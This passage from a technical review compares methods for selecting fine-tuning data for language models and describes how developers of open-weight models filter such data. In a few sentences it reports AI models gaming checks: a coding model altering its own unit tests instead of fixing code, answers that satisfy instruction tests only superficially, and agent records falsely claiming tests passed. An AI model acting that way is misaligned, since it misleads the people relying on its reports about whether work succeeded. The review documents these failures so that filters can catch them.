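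GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's replies to AlpacaEval prompts with those of a model trained on a random subset, with a correction for length. Only DEITA won consistently, and it lost nearly 15% of its lead when the subset grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best strategy at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so a developer who tested the methods at the smaller size would have picked the wrong one for the larger. The comparisons used 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of about three percentage points, so many of the smaller wins and losses could be chance.

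The ranking also changed with the benchmark. Random selection was clearly the worst strategy on MMLU but competitive on an average of seven tasks. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, had almost no correlation with the AlpacaEval win rate at the smallest budget and a nearly negative correlation at the largest. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the more faithful of two replies, training on the full pool beat training on any subset, random or selected.

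Their "strict random" baseline sampled only from examples that none of the four strategies had chosen at the largest budget. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most settings, so the strategies together were selecting for something useful. That may have been length, since one of the four had removed all the longest answers from the pool.

### Self-scores on a million examples

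Developers now select from much larger pools. Xia and colleagues chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and from about 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. They compared six methods that need no outside judge. Three were IFD, SelectIT and LESS, and a fourth kept the examples with the highest loss. The fifth, DiverseEvol, repeatedly adds the examples farthest from those already chosen. The sixth, ZIP, selects a subset that compresses badly, because repetitive text compresses well. The table gives the average of six scores for reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

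| Selection | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five runs | 53.0 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| Random, lowest to highest run | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
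| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| All of the data | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. As they describe it, their test ranks scores from different benchmarks together, so it was very unlikely to detect a difference. Qwen2 scores about 80 on maths and under 40 on instruction following, and adding two points to all of one method's scores would barely change the ranking.

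The selection scores hurt more often than they helped. If a method performed the same as random selection, its single run would have a one in six chance of beating all five random runs and the same chance of losing to all five. Across 24 comparisons, that predicts about four wins and four losses. The table contains five wins and ten losses, and most of the losses come from IFD and LESS.

To see whether lost variety was the cause, Xia and colleagues grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the top scorers from each. This raised the highest-loss method's average by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2, and IFD's by 2.4 with Llama 3. The other changes were under a point, including a slight drop for IFD with Qwen2. None of the four methods they tried with clustering reached the average for random subsets on either model.

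Taking the longest examples from each cluster did better. Llama 3 scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, two to three points above the random average, and its WildChat score was also higher than with the full dataset. Qwen2 gained nothing. The budget was set in examples, not tokens, so part of Llama's gain may come from training on more text.

### Selecting for a known task

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 training examples for Llama 2 7B from the 5.8 million unfiltered examples behind the Allen Institute's Tulu 2 models, then did the same from a random 200,000 of those examples. They averaged the results over seven benchmarks.

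| Selection | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, with the GTR embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run, because of the cost |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

IFD selected worse examples when the pool was 29 times larger. The number selected stayed the same, so the cutoff tightened from the top 5% to the top 0.17%. Stricter selection also strengthens any trait that wrongly raises the score.

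RDS+, the method with the highest average on both pools, measures relevance rather than quality. It needs a query set of tens to hundreds of examples from the target task. RDS+ runs every example in the pool through the model that will later be trained and averages the last layer's token representations, with weights that depend on position. It compares each average with those of the queries by cosine similarity, then cycles through the queries, picking the most similar remaining example for each, until it reaches the budget. A larger pool offers closer matches, and with the GSM8K maths questions as the target, the score rose from 20.9 on the smaller pool to 33.9 on the larger one.

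The RDS+ average of 50.5 comes from seven separate models, each fine-tuned on data chosen for one benchmark, a setup that favors RDS+. Ivison and colleagues therefore also selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. RDS+ then averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the hand-curated Tulu 2 mixture and 47.5 for balanced random selection. RDS+ still averaged 50.4 when its queries came from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts outside the test suite.

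That last result did not carry over to a newer model and pool. With 939,000 examples selected for Llama 3.1 8B from the unfiltered Tulu 3 data, RDS+ scored 76.1 using queries like the tests and 67.3 using Arena Hard queries. Balanced random selection scored 74.7, and the official Tulu 3 mixture scored 73.3. A developer who can specify the target tasks has good reason to use RDS+, but here the mismatched queries lowered the score by 7.4 points relative to balanced random selection, while the matched ones raised it by 1.4.

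### Outside judges at the same scale

Xia and colleagues left out scorers such as GPT-4 as too expensive for pools of this size. Ivison and colleagues tested losses, embeddings and gradients. Neither study tried a model judge or a reward model, so their results do not show whether judges' scores beat random selection on large pools.

In Pang and colleagues' tests on 300,000 examples with Llama 3.1 8B, selecting data by any of three judges' uncorrected grades beat random selection by 1.8 to 3.3 points. The H-MSAE experiments on Tulu 3's 939,000 examples also tested several older methods that rely on scores from outside models. The table leaves out the base version of Qwen3 8B, where the random baseline had a bad run. It includes IFD, which uses no judge, for comparison. The average weights checkable and judge-graded tests equally.

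| Selection method | Average lead over random, in points | Models on which it beat random |
|---|---|---|
| DEITA: quality and complexity scores, no near-duplicates | 0.0 | 2 of 5 |
| IFD | +0.9 | 4 of 5 |
| CaR: best scorers within each cluster | +1.2 | 5 of 5 |
| QDIT: quality and coverage together | +1.4 | 5 of 5 |
| MIG: quality spread over topic tags | +1.6 | 5 of 5 |

DEITA, the only consistent winner in Diddee and Ippolito's tests, only matched random selection here. The methods that spread quality scores over the pool beat random selection by a small margin on every model. These are single runs, and if all five models used the same random subset, an unlucky draw would have biased every comparison in the same direction. Cui and colleagues repeated one comparison with three seeds, on Qwen3 4B with length caps, and selecting by quality alone beat random selection by 1.5 points overall.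 Judge-derived scores therefore probably help by a point or two at this scale.

The evidence for reward models is more indirect. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) keeps a fixed share of a pool of answers by reward, then checks the kept answers against separate human-style ratings. The reward model that was best at ranking answers to the same prompt selected a worse set than a model trained so that each prompt's average reward matched the average rating of its answers.

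They also tried subtracting each prompt's average reward, which leaves only the ranking within the prompt. This lowered the helpfulness of the selected set for all six open reward models and both closed judges they tested. So a reward's level carries some information across prompts, even though ordinary preference training leaves it undetermined. Their protocol rates the selected data but not a model trained on it, and selection can raise the ratings by dropping whole kinds of prompt.

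### Training settings that reverse a ranking

Every comparison so far also depends on the learning rate and how long the models trained. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, re-examined the finding that the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples train a better model than LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked ones. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both sets with two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, 16 settings in all. GPT-4o compared the replies on three sets of chat prompts.

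The Alpaca examples won on all three sets of prompts in at least five settings, and LIMA won on all three in at least two. A researcher could have reported either result without doing anything unusual. Moon and colleagues add that at the best settings they found, the Alpaca examples are arguably still the better set, in line with the original paper.

Changing the training settings mattered far more than changing the data. On one set of 180 prompts, a LIMA model trained with the first setting beat a LIMA model trained with the twelfth by 146 to 27. The best settings used 15 passes through the data. Most of the published experiments that Moon and colleagues surveyed used three, which is about 24 training steps with 1,000 examples and batches of 128. Diddee and Ippolito used that recipe for their smallest budget, so their comparison at 1,000 examples may show which data a model learns from fastest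 more than which data is best.

### Why the gains shrink

A small, uniform pool like Alpaca, which one model wrote, contains many short or wrong answers to similar prompts, and a crude filter can remove them. In a mixed pool, a single score mostly separates one source from another. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD tended to select examples from FLAN, while the highest-loss method tended to select from ShareGPT, a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. Pool size only partly explains when selection works, since scores also fail on small, uniform pools. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested five measures of difficulty on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and random selection was often the best method.

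They attribute this to coverage. They cluster the training data and use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the clusters' shares of a subset with their shares of the full data. The divergence is 0 when the shares match and at most 0.69. For example, if three clusters hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and a subset selected by difficulty score draws 10%, 20% and 70% of its examples from them, the divergence is 0.15. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence, and subsets with higher divergence tended to give lower accuracy (rank correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). Subset size may account for part of that correlation, because larger subsets resemble the full data more closely and also train better models.

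*Weak baselines.* On Llama 3 and OpenHermes, the five random runs had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If six methods were all exactly as good as random selection, the best of them would still beat the random average by about 1.2 points, which is as large as many published gains. The type of random sampling also matters. Two sources dominate the Tulu 2 pool, and sampling evenly from every source raised the AlpacaEval score in the 5.8-million test from 15.1 to 29.0. Any selection method that happens to avoid those two sources will look good compared with plain random sampling.

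Using the same judge to select training data and grade the trained model can inflate a result, as in TACOS, where GPT-4 did both. This doesn't explain why IFD, which selects data without a judge, does so well on chat tests graded by one. Ivison and colleagues attribute that to the data, because AlpacaEval scores rise when a model trains on answers from GPT models. A separate grader that favors similar answers would therefore give only limited protection against inflated results.

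The choice of benchmark explains more of the disagreement between papers than any other factor here. A model trained on 326,000 examples that IFD selected from the Tulu 2 pool scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, 14 points higher than a model trained on a balanced random selection. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, the IFD model scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for the random-selection model. Xia and colleagues did not use a judge-graded chat test, where selection methods tend to show their largest gains.

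A stronger base model may have less to gain from choosing its data. In Xia and colleagues' tests on OpenHermes, training on all of the data instead of a random 10,000 examples added 4.2 points for Llama 3 but only 1.6 for Qwen2, and selecting by length helped only Llama 3. This evidence is thin because the two models differ in many ways besides strength. The gains in the H-MSAE experiments also did not shrink steadily as the models grew.

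### Methods that do beat random selection

Li and colleagues' answer-divergence method has some of the strongest recent results. For each prompt, the model being trained writes five answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The method turns each answer into a vector of length 1 and computes two numbers. If μ is the average of the five vectors,

spread = 1 − (length of μ)²

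and

shape = 1 − share of the variation that lies along its main direction

The spread is 0 when all five answers are alike. The shape is close to 0 when the answers differ in only one respect, such as length, and higher when they differ in several ways. The score is 0.6 times the spread plus 0.4 times the shape. If μ has a length of 0.8 and the main direction holds 60% of the variation, the spread is 0.36, the shape is 0.4 and the score is about 0.38. The score doesn't use the answer in the training data, so the method looks for prompts on which the model's answers vary and doesn't check whether the training answers are good.

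The table gives the average over reasoning, knowledge and coding tests for 10,000 selected examples, with five training runs for every figure.

| Model and pool | Random | Answer divergence | All of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca with GPT-4 answers | 46.1 | 50.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, WizardLM | 48.0 | 51.7 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 38.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca with GPT-4 answers | 66.8 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
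| Qwen2.5 7B, WizardLM | 64.7 | 67.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, step-by-step reasoning | 60.1 | 62.7 | 59.4 |

Selecting the lowest-ranked 10,000 examples of the Alpaca pool instead gave Llama 3 a score of 37.9, well below random, so the ranking is informative. But the method is fragile, since using either number alone, or sampling the answers at a temperature of 2.0 instead of 1.4, gave a score of about 43.8, also below random. Li and colleagues ran these checks on the same benchmarks they report, so the settings may be fitted to those tests. However, the same settings also beat random selection on the other two pools and with the other model.

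Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, assume that the developer has about a thousand examples from the target task. The ideal score for a pool example x would be how much a training step on x lowers the loss on a target example z. Measuring this directly would mean re-evaluating the target set once for every example in the pool. For a small step, however,

fall in loss on z after a step on x ≈ learning rate × (gradient at z · gradient at x)

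The right-hand side is symmetric in x and z, so Jain and colleagues train briefly on the target examples and measure how the model's predictions on each pool example change. This takes two passes over the pool and no per-example gradients. They split the pool into ten groups by length, because short examples otherwise score too high, and select the highest scorers from each group. These fill half of the budget, and randomly chosen examples fill the rest.

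Their test was unusually careful. They repeated everything ten times with fresh data, trained every model for the same number of steps regardless of subset size, and tuned the learning rate for random selection, which puts their own method at a disadvantage. With Llama 3 8B and 8,192 examples selected from a pool of about 37,000, their method gave a lower loss on the target task than random selection in all five set-ups and beat LESS in four. The gain sometimes matched that from doubling the number of examples, but it was small when the whole pool already came from the target dataset. However, they measured loss on held-out answers, so a model could score well by closely imitating mediocre answers.

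Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, avoid even the brief training run by placing trusted examples in the prompt:

score = loss on the answer − loss on the answer with the trusted examples in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues turn the scores into weights within each training batch, with 1 for the highest score and 0 for the lowest. If the trusted examples lower the losses on three training examples by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are 1, 0.2 and 0. At least one example in every batch therefore gets no weight, even if the whole batch is good. The scores change as the model learns. They report consistent improvements in supervised fine-tuning and in two methods that train on preferences.

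Pandia and colleagues ignored quality and selected one example from each cluster, with as many clusters as they wanted examples. On their single-subject datasets, this did about as well as random selection and varied less from one budget to the next. On the varied Tulu 3 mixture, it beat every other method at small budgets. These results fit with the small, regular leads of the methods that spread quality scores across the pool.

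### What selection costs

Diddee and Ippolito compared the cost of selecting data, including hourly machine rental and the fees for AlpaGasus's grader, with the cost of fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on the whole pool.

| Pool | Grading, AlpaGasus | IFD | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 15,000 | $4 | $32 | $10 | $5 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | $13 | $111 | $34 | $16 |
| FLAN, 88,000 | $21 | $188 | $57 | $29 |
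| Evol-Instruct, 196,000 | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

In seven of the twelve cases, selecting the data cost more than training on all of it. IFD was always more expensive than full training, and grading with GPT-3.5 was always cheaper. Trying all three scorers on Alpaca would cost about ten times as much as training on the full dataset. The IFD figures come from scoring with a 7-billion-parameter model, and scoring with the smaller GPT-2 costs much less. A judge's grades can also be reused in many later training runs, but the table doesn't include this reuse.

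Selecting a small subset from a large pool can take far more computation than training on it. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model uses 2 units of computation to read a token and 6 to train on it, or 12 for two training passes. Reading 5.8 million examples once therefore takes as much computation as fully training on about 970,000 of them. If only 10,000 are selected, that computation would be better spent training on a larger random subset. In their experiments, RDS+ beat random selection at equal total computation only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. Some methods are too slow to use at that scale. Xia and colleagues needed about a week to select 50,000 examples with ZIP, and gave up on another method, Nuggets, after estimating that it would take over 2,000 hours on 40 graphics processors.

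### What a fair test needs

None of these studies meets every condition below, though Jain and colleagues' test meets several.

1. Every method needs repeated runs, with a new random subset each time. If a method has one run, it takes 19 random runs before even a clear win can reach a p-value of 0.05 in a rank test. Three runs of each can just reach it, and five of each can reach 0.004.
2. The random baseline should draw evenly from the sources and match the selected subset's tokens, since a budget counted in examples favours long answers and, as Necula and colleagues found, even a fixed token budget favours subsets with short prompts.
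3. Each subset deserves its own best training settings from a small grid. Where that costs too much, tuning them for the random baseline is the conservative choice.
4. The grader of the finished models should have no part in choosing the data, and the results should include tests with answer keys, listed separately from the chat scores.
5. A method meant for a pool of a million examples has to be tested on one, at several budgets, because rankings at 5,000 examples can reverse at 10,000.
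6. A model trained on the lowest scorers shows whether the score orders the data at all.
7. The computation spent on scoring belongs in the comparison. A random subset that is larger by the same amount of computation is the baseline a developer with a fixed budget would actually use.

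## How do developers of open-weight models score their fine-tuning data?

Studies of data selection mostly start from public datasets. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually generate much of their fine-tuning data with other models, then pass it through several filters in sequence and describe the result in a technical report. These reports rarely meet the conditions of a fair test, but they show which scores developers rely on for the models they release.

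### The Llama 3 pipeline

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an influential early pipeline from Meta in which models generated most of the data. For each prompt from its human annotators, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers from its best version of Llama 3 so far and kept the one its reward model scored highest. It then used simple rules to deal with problems it had noticed, such as too many emojis and exclamation marks.

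A version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to recognise topics, then put each remaining example in a broad category, such as mathematical reasoning, and a narrow one, such as geometry and trigonometry. A reward model and Llama 3 itself scored quality. An example passed the reward model's check if its reward was in the top quarter. Llama 3 rated general English answers on a three-point scale (accuracy, instruction following and tone) and code on a two-point scale (bugs and the user's intention). An example passed this check only with the maximum score.

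The two scorers often disagreed. Meta kept any example that passed either one, and reports that combining them gave the best recall (the share of all good examples that a filter keeps) on an internal test set. This result was guaranteed, because accepting whatever either scorer accepts can't give lower recall than using one scorer alone. The combined rule can also let more bad examples through, and Meta gives no figure for those.

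Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are good. The reward model passes 150 of them along with 100 bad ones, and Llama passes 180 of them along with 120 bad ones. If the two scorers make their mistakes independently, the options are:

| Rule | Answers kept | Share of the kept answers that are good | Share of all good answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 250 | 60% | 50% |
| Llama's rating alone | 300 | 60% | 60% |
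| Either one | 443 | 54% | 80% |
| Both | 107 | 84% | 30% |

Accepting examples that pass either test makes sense when good data is scarce, but a developer with far more data than the budget allows would do better to require both. The reward cut-off has another weakness if Meta applied it across the whole dataset, because ordinary preference training doesn't make rewards comparable between prompts.

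### Difficulty and near-duplicates

Meta also scored difficulty in two ways. Llama 3 rated each conversation on a three-point scale, and Llama 3 70B listed the intentions in each prompt, on the assumption that a prompt with more intentions is more complex. The second method comes from *#InsTag* by Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), who had ChatGPT tag the queries in public fine-tuning datasets in its own words. This produced over 100,000 tags, many of them variants of one another. They dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. They then merged variant spellings and word forms, which left 7,157, and tags with similar meanings, which left 6,587. They also merged tags that almost always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

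GPT-4 checked 4,000 cases. In one half, it judged the tags appropriate to the query 96.1% of the time, and in the other, it judged that a tag kept the same meaning across queries 86.6% of the time. Lu and colleagues defined a dataset's diversity as the share of all tags it covers, and its complexity as the average number of tags per query. As expected, a version of Alpaca that a model had made harder averaged more tags than the original. The researchers selected 6,000 complex, diverse examples and fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter models on them. The models scored 6.44 and 6.55 on MT-Bench, ahead of several assistants trained on much more data, although those assistants differed in other ways too.

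Counting the intentions in a prompt measures how many things it asks for, not how hard they are. A request to translate a letter, shorten it and put the main points in a table might get three tags, while a one-line olympiad problem might get one.

Meta's last step was to remove near-duplicates. It grouped whole conversations into clusters and sorted each cluster by quality score times difficulty score. It then went down each list, keeping an example only if it wasn't too similar to any already kept. This applies DEITA's similarity rule within clusters, and sorting by the product of the scores again favours hard prompts.

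Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to give each sampled answer to a coding prompt up to one point each for correctness and style, and at first kept only answers that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter removed too many of the hard prompts. For example, if half the prompts are hard, and answers pass 80% of the time on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones, hard prompts make up only 20% of the remaining data. Meta recovered the loss by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

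Meta trained for several passes on some high-quality sources and sampled less from others. This amounts to weighting by source, as Ociepa and colleagues did for Bielik, except that Meta varied how often examples appeared instead of multiplying their loss by a factor.

### Tests in place of grades

Meta found that training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own coding answers didn't help and could even hurt. To avoid relying on the model's own judgments, Meta generated about a million coding conversations and ran each solution through programs that detect syntax errors and bad style, then through unit tests, which are small programs that check the output. When a solution failed, Meta gave the model the error messages and had it try again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but were corrected this way, and only conversations that passed every check went into the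 training data. The model wrote the unit tests itself and could respond to a failure by changing the test instead of the code, which makes the check a little weaker.

A reliable test result is closer to a confidence score than a judge's grade is. If an answer passes, the developer can treat it as a competent demonstrator's work and give it a weight of 1.

Later developers check answers automatically wherever they can. The *Olmo 3* team had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, write up to 16 answers to each Python problem and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with precise constraints, such as a word limit, a small program checks each constraint. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA verified 920,000 mathematical proofs with the proof checker Lean and kept 300,000 after further filtering. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes filtering programming solutions for speed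 as well as correctness. Its developers sampled several solutions to each problem, ran them, and estimated how running time grows with input size.

Tests miss some flaws, so developers add other filters. NVIDIA had a model judge remove answers that followed instructions only superficially. For example, an assistant told to use a word three times could pass a test by adding the word at the end of its answer. Meta trained reward models to catch solutions that reach the right result through a wrong step. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Beam's developers kept only runs that earned the full reward and fit within about 64,000 tokens, then had graders reject those with useless or repeated tool calls. They also checked that the tests gave a reward of 1 to a known solution, where one existed, and 0 to doing nothing.

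Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, have their own faults. NVIDIA found that repeated phrases were a strong sign of a bad trace, and removed traces with heavy repetition. It also removed traces containing patterns such as "our nation", because some of the models that wrote the data slipped into nationalistic language. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using models to find answers that mixed languages unnaturally. Its final dataset has 871,000 examples and 7.23 billion tokens, about 8,300 per example, so a single bad trace can contain as much text as dozens of ordinary chat answers.

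Developers don't check everything they could. About 753,000 examples in the Olmo 3 mixture, a third of the total, are maths problems from an existing collection. The team regenerated incomplete solutions and discarded any that were still incomplete, but describes no check of the final answers.

For open-ended chat, where no test exists, neither the Olmo team nor NVIDIA describes grading each answer. They used general filters for repetition and formatting, and in effect placed their confidence in the strong models that wrote the replies, such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

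### Judges that remain

*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for maths and web research, describes one of the more extensive uses of a model judge. The developers first use rules to remove broken examples. A judge calibrated against human annotations then grades the rest for educational value, soundness, coherence, factual consistency and safety. Fixed rules turn the grades into quality tiers. The developers keep the top tier, send borderline examples for further checks and discard the rest. They kept 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 reasoning examples, or 58%.

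They also scored 277,298 records of agents editing software that they couldn't run. The score rewarded signs of careful work, such as a coherent change to the code, and penalised claims that a test had passed when no test had run. They kept the top 30,000, with at most 800 from any one project. The lowest and median scores in this set were both 97, so at least half of the records tied at the minimum.

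The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of cut-off. For the audio model *Bagpiper* (2026), developers kept examples whose average grade over five criteria was above 3. About 75% of the pool passed when Qwen3-235B was the judge, while all of it passed with GPT-OSS-120B, which gave three quarters of its grades at 4.75 or higher. Qwen's grades were also close together, with a median of 3.19, so raising the cut-off from 3 to 3.2 would have reduced the share kept to less than half.

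### Pass rates and middling difficulty

Developers can also use tests to measure a problem's difficulty. They have a reference model attempt the problem several times and record its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The pass rate measures how hard the problem is for that model, whereas a judge gives an opinion of how hard it looks.

Developers often use it to remove problems at both ends. For reinforcement learning, the Nanbeige team kept problems that its model solved in one to five of eight attempts. NVIDIA removed tasks that the fine-tuned Nemotron model always solved, then moved from easier to harder tasks as training went on. The reason lies in the algorithm. GRPO, which both NVIDIA and the ZGCM-1 team used, learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when they all get the same reward. If the model's true pass rate is p,

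chance that n attempts all pass or all fail = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.99.

Supervised fine-tuning makes no such comparison, so it needs a different argument. If the model already solves a problem every time, it learns little from another correct answer. Problems that it almost never solves are risky because a larger share of the answers that pass are wrong. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct solution and 2% of the wrong ones. If half of the attempts are correct, 98% of the solutions that pass are correct. If only 1% of the attempts are correct, another 1.98% are wrong but still pass, so about two thirds of the passing solutions are wrong. A problem that no attempt solves may have a faulty answer key or lack necessary information. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues found that the facts a model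 could produce only some of the time made the best training data.

*SWE-Master* (2026) tests filtering by difficulty on agents that fix software bugs. The developers removed every problem that all attempts solved or all attempts failed. The fine-tuned agent then fixed 57.8% of test issues, compared with 54.2% without the filter. The unfiltered data consisted of randomly chosen successful attempts, so it already excluded problems that no attempt solved, and the gain came from removing problems that every attempt solved. The result supports dropping easy problems but doesn't show whether hard ones do harm. It has no error bars.

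*TACO* (2026) applies the same idea to tools. Its developers wanted examples in which an agent needs to write code to examine an image, so they dropped those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer without tools, as measured over eight attempts. They also reran all the code and discarded examples whose recorded output didn't match the new output, since these would teach the model to invent results.

Some developers select the hardest problems instead. According to *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), a common method is to have a strong model rate how hard each question is, then keep only the hardest, which works better than choosing the longest reasoning traces. The two approaches can be compatible. If a strong teacher has already solved a problem, a correct solution exists even when the student always fails, so the main remaining risk is that the student can't learn from it.

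Pass rates measured on a few attempts are noisy. A problem with a true pass rate of 70% has about a 45% chance of five or fewer successes in eight attempts, in which case Nanbeige's rule would keep it.

The pass rate affects the training mix even when nobody filters by it, because a developer who trains on every correct answer gives the most weight to the problems the model solves most often. The Beam team's limit of three runs per task reduces this imbalance.

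### The reports compared

| Model | Scorers | Rule for keeping an example | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Reward model, Llama's own ratings, tests for code | Top quarter of rewards or maximum rating | – |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Tests, constraint checkers, fixed rules | Passes its checks, complete, little repetition | 2.3 million examples |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Proof checker, constraint checkers, model judges, fixed rules | Passes its checks, no heavy repetition | 300,000 of 920,000 proofs; 18 million examples in all |
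| Step 3.5 Flash (2026) | Fixed rules, models that detect mixed languages | No repetition, harmful content or unnatural mixing | 871,000 examples |
| Nanbeige4.1-3B (2026), code only | Tests, analysis of running time | Correct and efficient | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | – | Described only as "high-quality" data | – |
| ZGCM-1 (2026) | Fixed rules, calibrated model judge | Quality tier | 58% of reasoning examples; 11% of scored software records |
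| Beam (2026), own tasks only | Tests, model graders | Full reward, fits 64K tokens, at most three runs per task | – |

Most of these figures describe the data left after filtering and omit the size of the original pool. The Step 3.5 Flash report, for example, gives the number of training examples (871,000) but not the share of candidates that the filters removed. Developers also rarely publish exact thresholds, and even Meta's detailed account omits the similarity limit for near-duplicates.

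### The few published ablations

An ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its effect, would show whether a filter helps. The Olmo 3 team ran ablations on data sources instead. It fine-tuned models on a base set of 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. Adding a set of verified reasoning problems, for example, raised the average score from 39.2 to 47.3. Replacing the base set's code with the team's own test-checked Python data lowered the average from 39.2 to 36.9. One coding benchmark rose by 3.1 points and another fell by 4.9, so passing the tests didn't make this data better overall. But the experiment compares whole sources, and the two code sources differed in more than correctness. The same is true of the Tulu mixtures, which the Allen Institute balanced by hand and which Ivison and colleagues later used to test automatic selection.

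Four of the papers that do test a filter give these results:

| Filter | What the score measures | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Master: removes problems always or never solved | Software issues fixed | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Dockerless: keeps the top 4,000 of 16,000 agent runs | Average of three software benchmarks | 44.8 (random 4,000) | 47.9 |
| 3DCodeFactory: grades runs against a rubric, 27-billion-parameter model | Average of three 3D-modelling benchmarks | 63.7 | 66.8 |
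| 3DCodeFactory: same filter, 9-billion-parameter model | Same | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| ZGCM-1: keeps the strictest tier, 1.145 million of 2.08 million examples | Average of six general benchmarks | 67.8 (all the data) | 68.8 |

*Dockerless* (2026) uses a scorer that judges a coding agent's work without running the code. The paper has the cleanest design because it compares the selected runs with a random subset of the same size. Training on all 16,000 unfiltered runs did not improve the model. On one benchmark, the model trained on the selected runs scored 60.6, against 60.0 for a model trained on 4,000 runs collected with working software environments, which take a lot of work to set up.

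*3DCodeFactory* (2026) reports a human check of its filter as well as the filter's effect on training. People judged 87.2% of the runs the rubric rejected to be defective, and the rubric caught 91.1% of all the runs they judged defective. The smaller model gained more than twice as much from the filter as the larger one, which fits the idea that stronger models need less protection from bad data.

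The ZGCM-1 team concludes from its own test that quality matters more than volume in fine-tuning, but the numbers support this only weakly. The average over six benchmarks rose by 1.05 points, and a single benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, BIG-Bench Hard, accounts for more than all of it:

| Benchmark | All 2.08 million | Strictest 1.145 million |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 58.5 | 68.6 |
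| MBPP+ (code) | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| MATH-500 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 73.8 | 67.6 |

Without BIG-Bench Hard, the average falls from 69.6 to 68.9. The test also lacks a random baseline, but it shows that the team could discard 45% of the data with little loss in performance, which saves training time.

The filters for agent data gained three to seven points, more than most selection methods gain on chat data. One likely reason is that a failed run is a much worse demonstration than a slightly dull chat answer. The runs in SWE-Master average over 90 turns, and a model that imitates a failed one learns a long series of steps that didn't solve the task.

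### Reinforcement learning afterwards

Fine-tuning is usually followed by other training, which can be much more influential than a filter. The Olmo 3 team published its 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. Direct preference optimisation came after SFT, followed by reinforcement learning, which the team later extended from 750 to 2,300 steps:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
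|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, corrected for length) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

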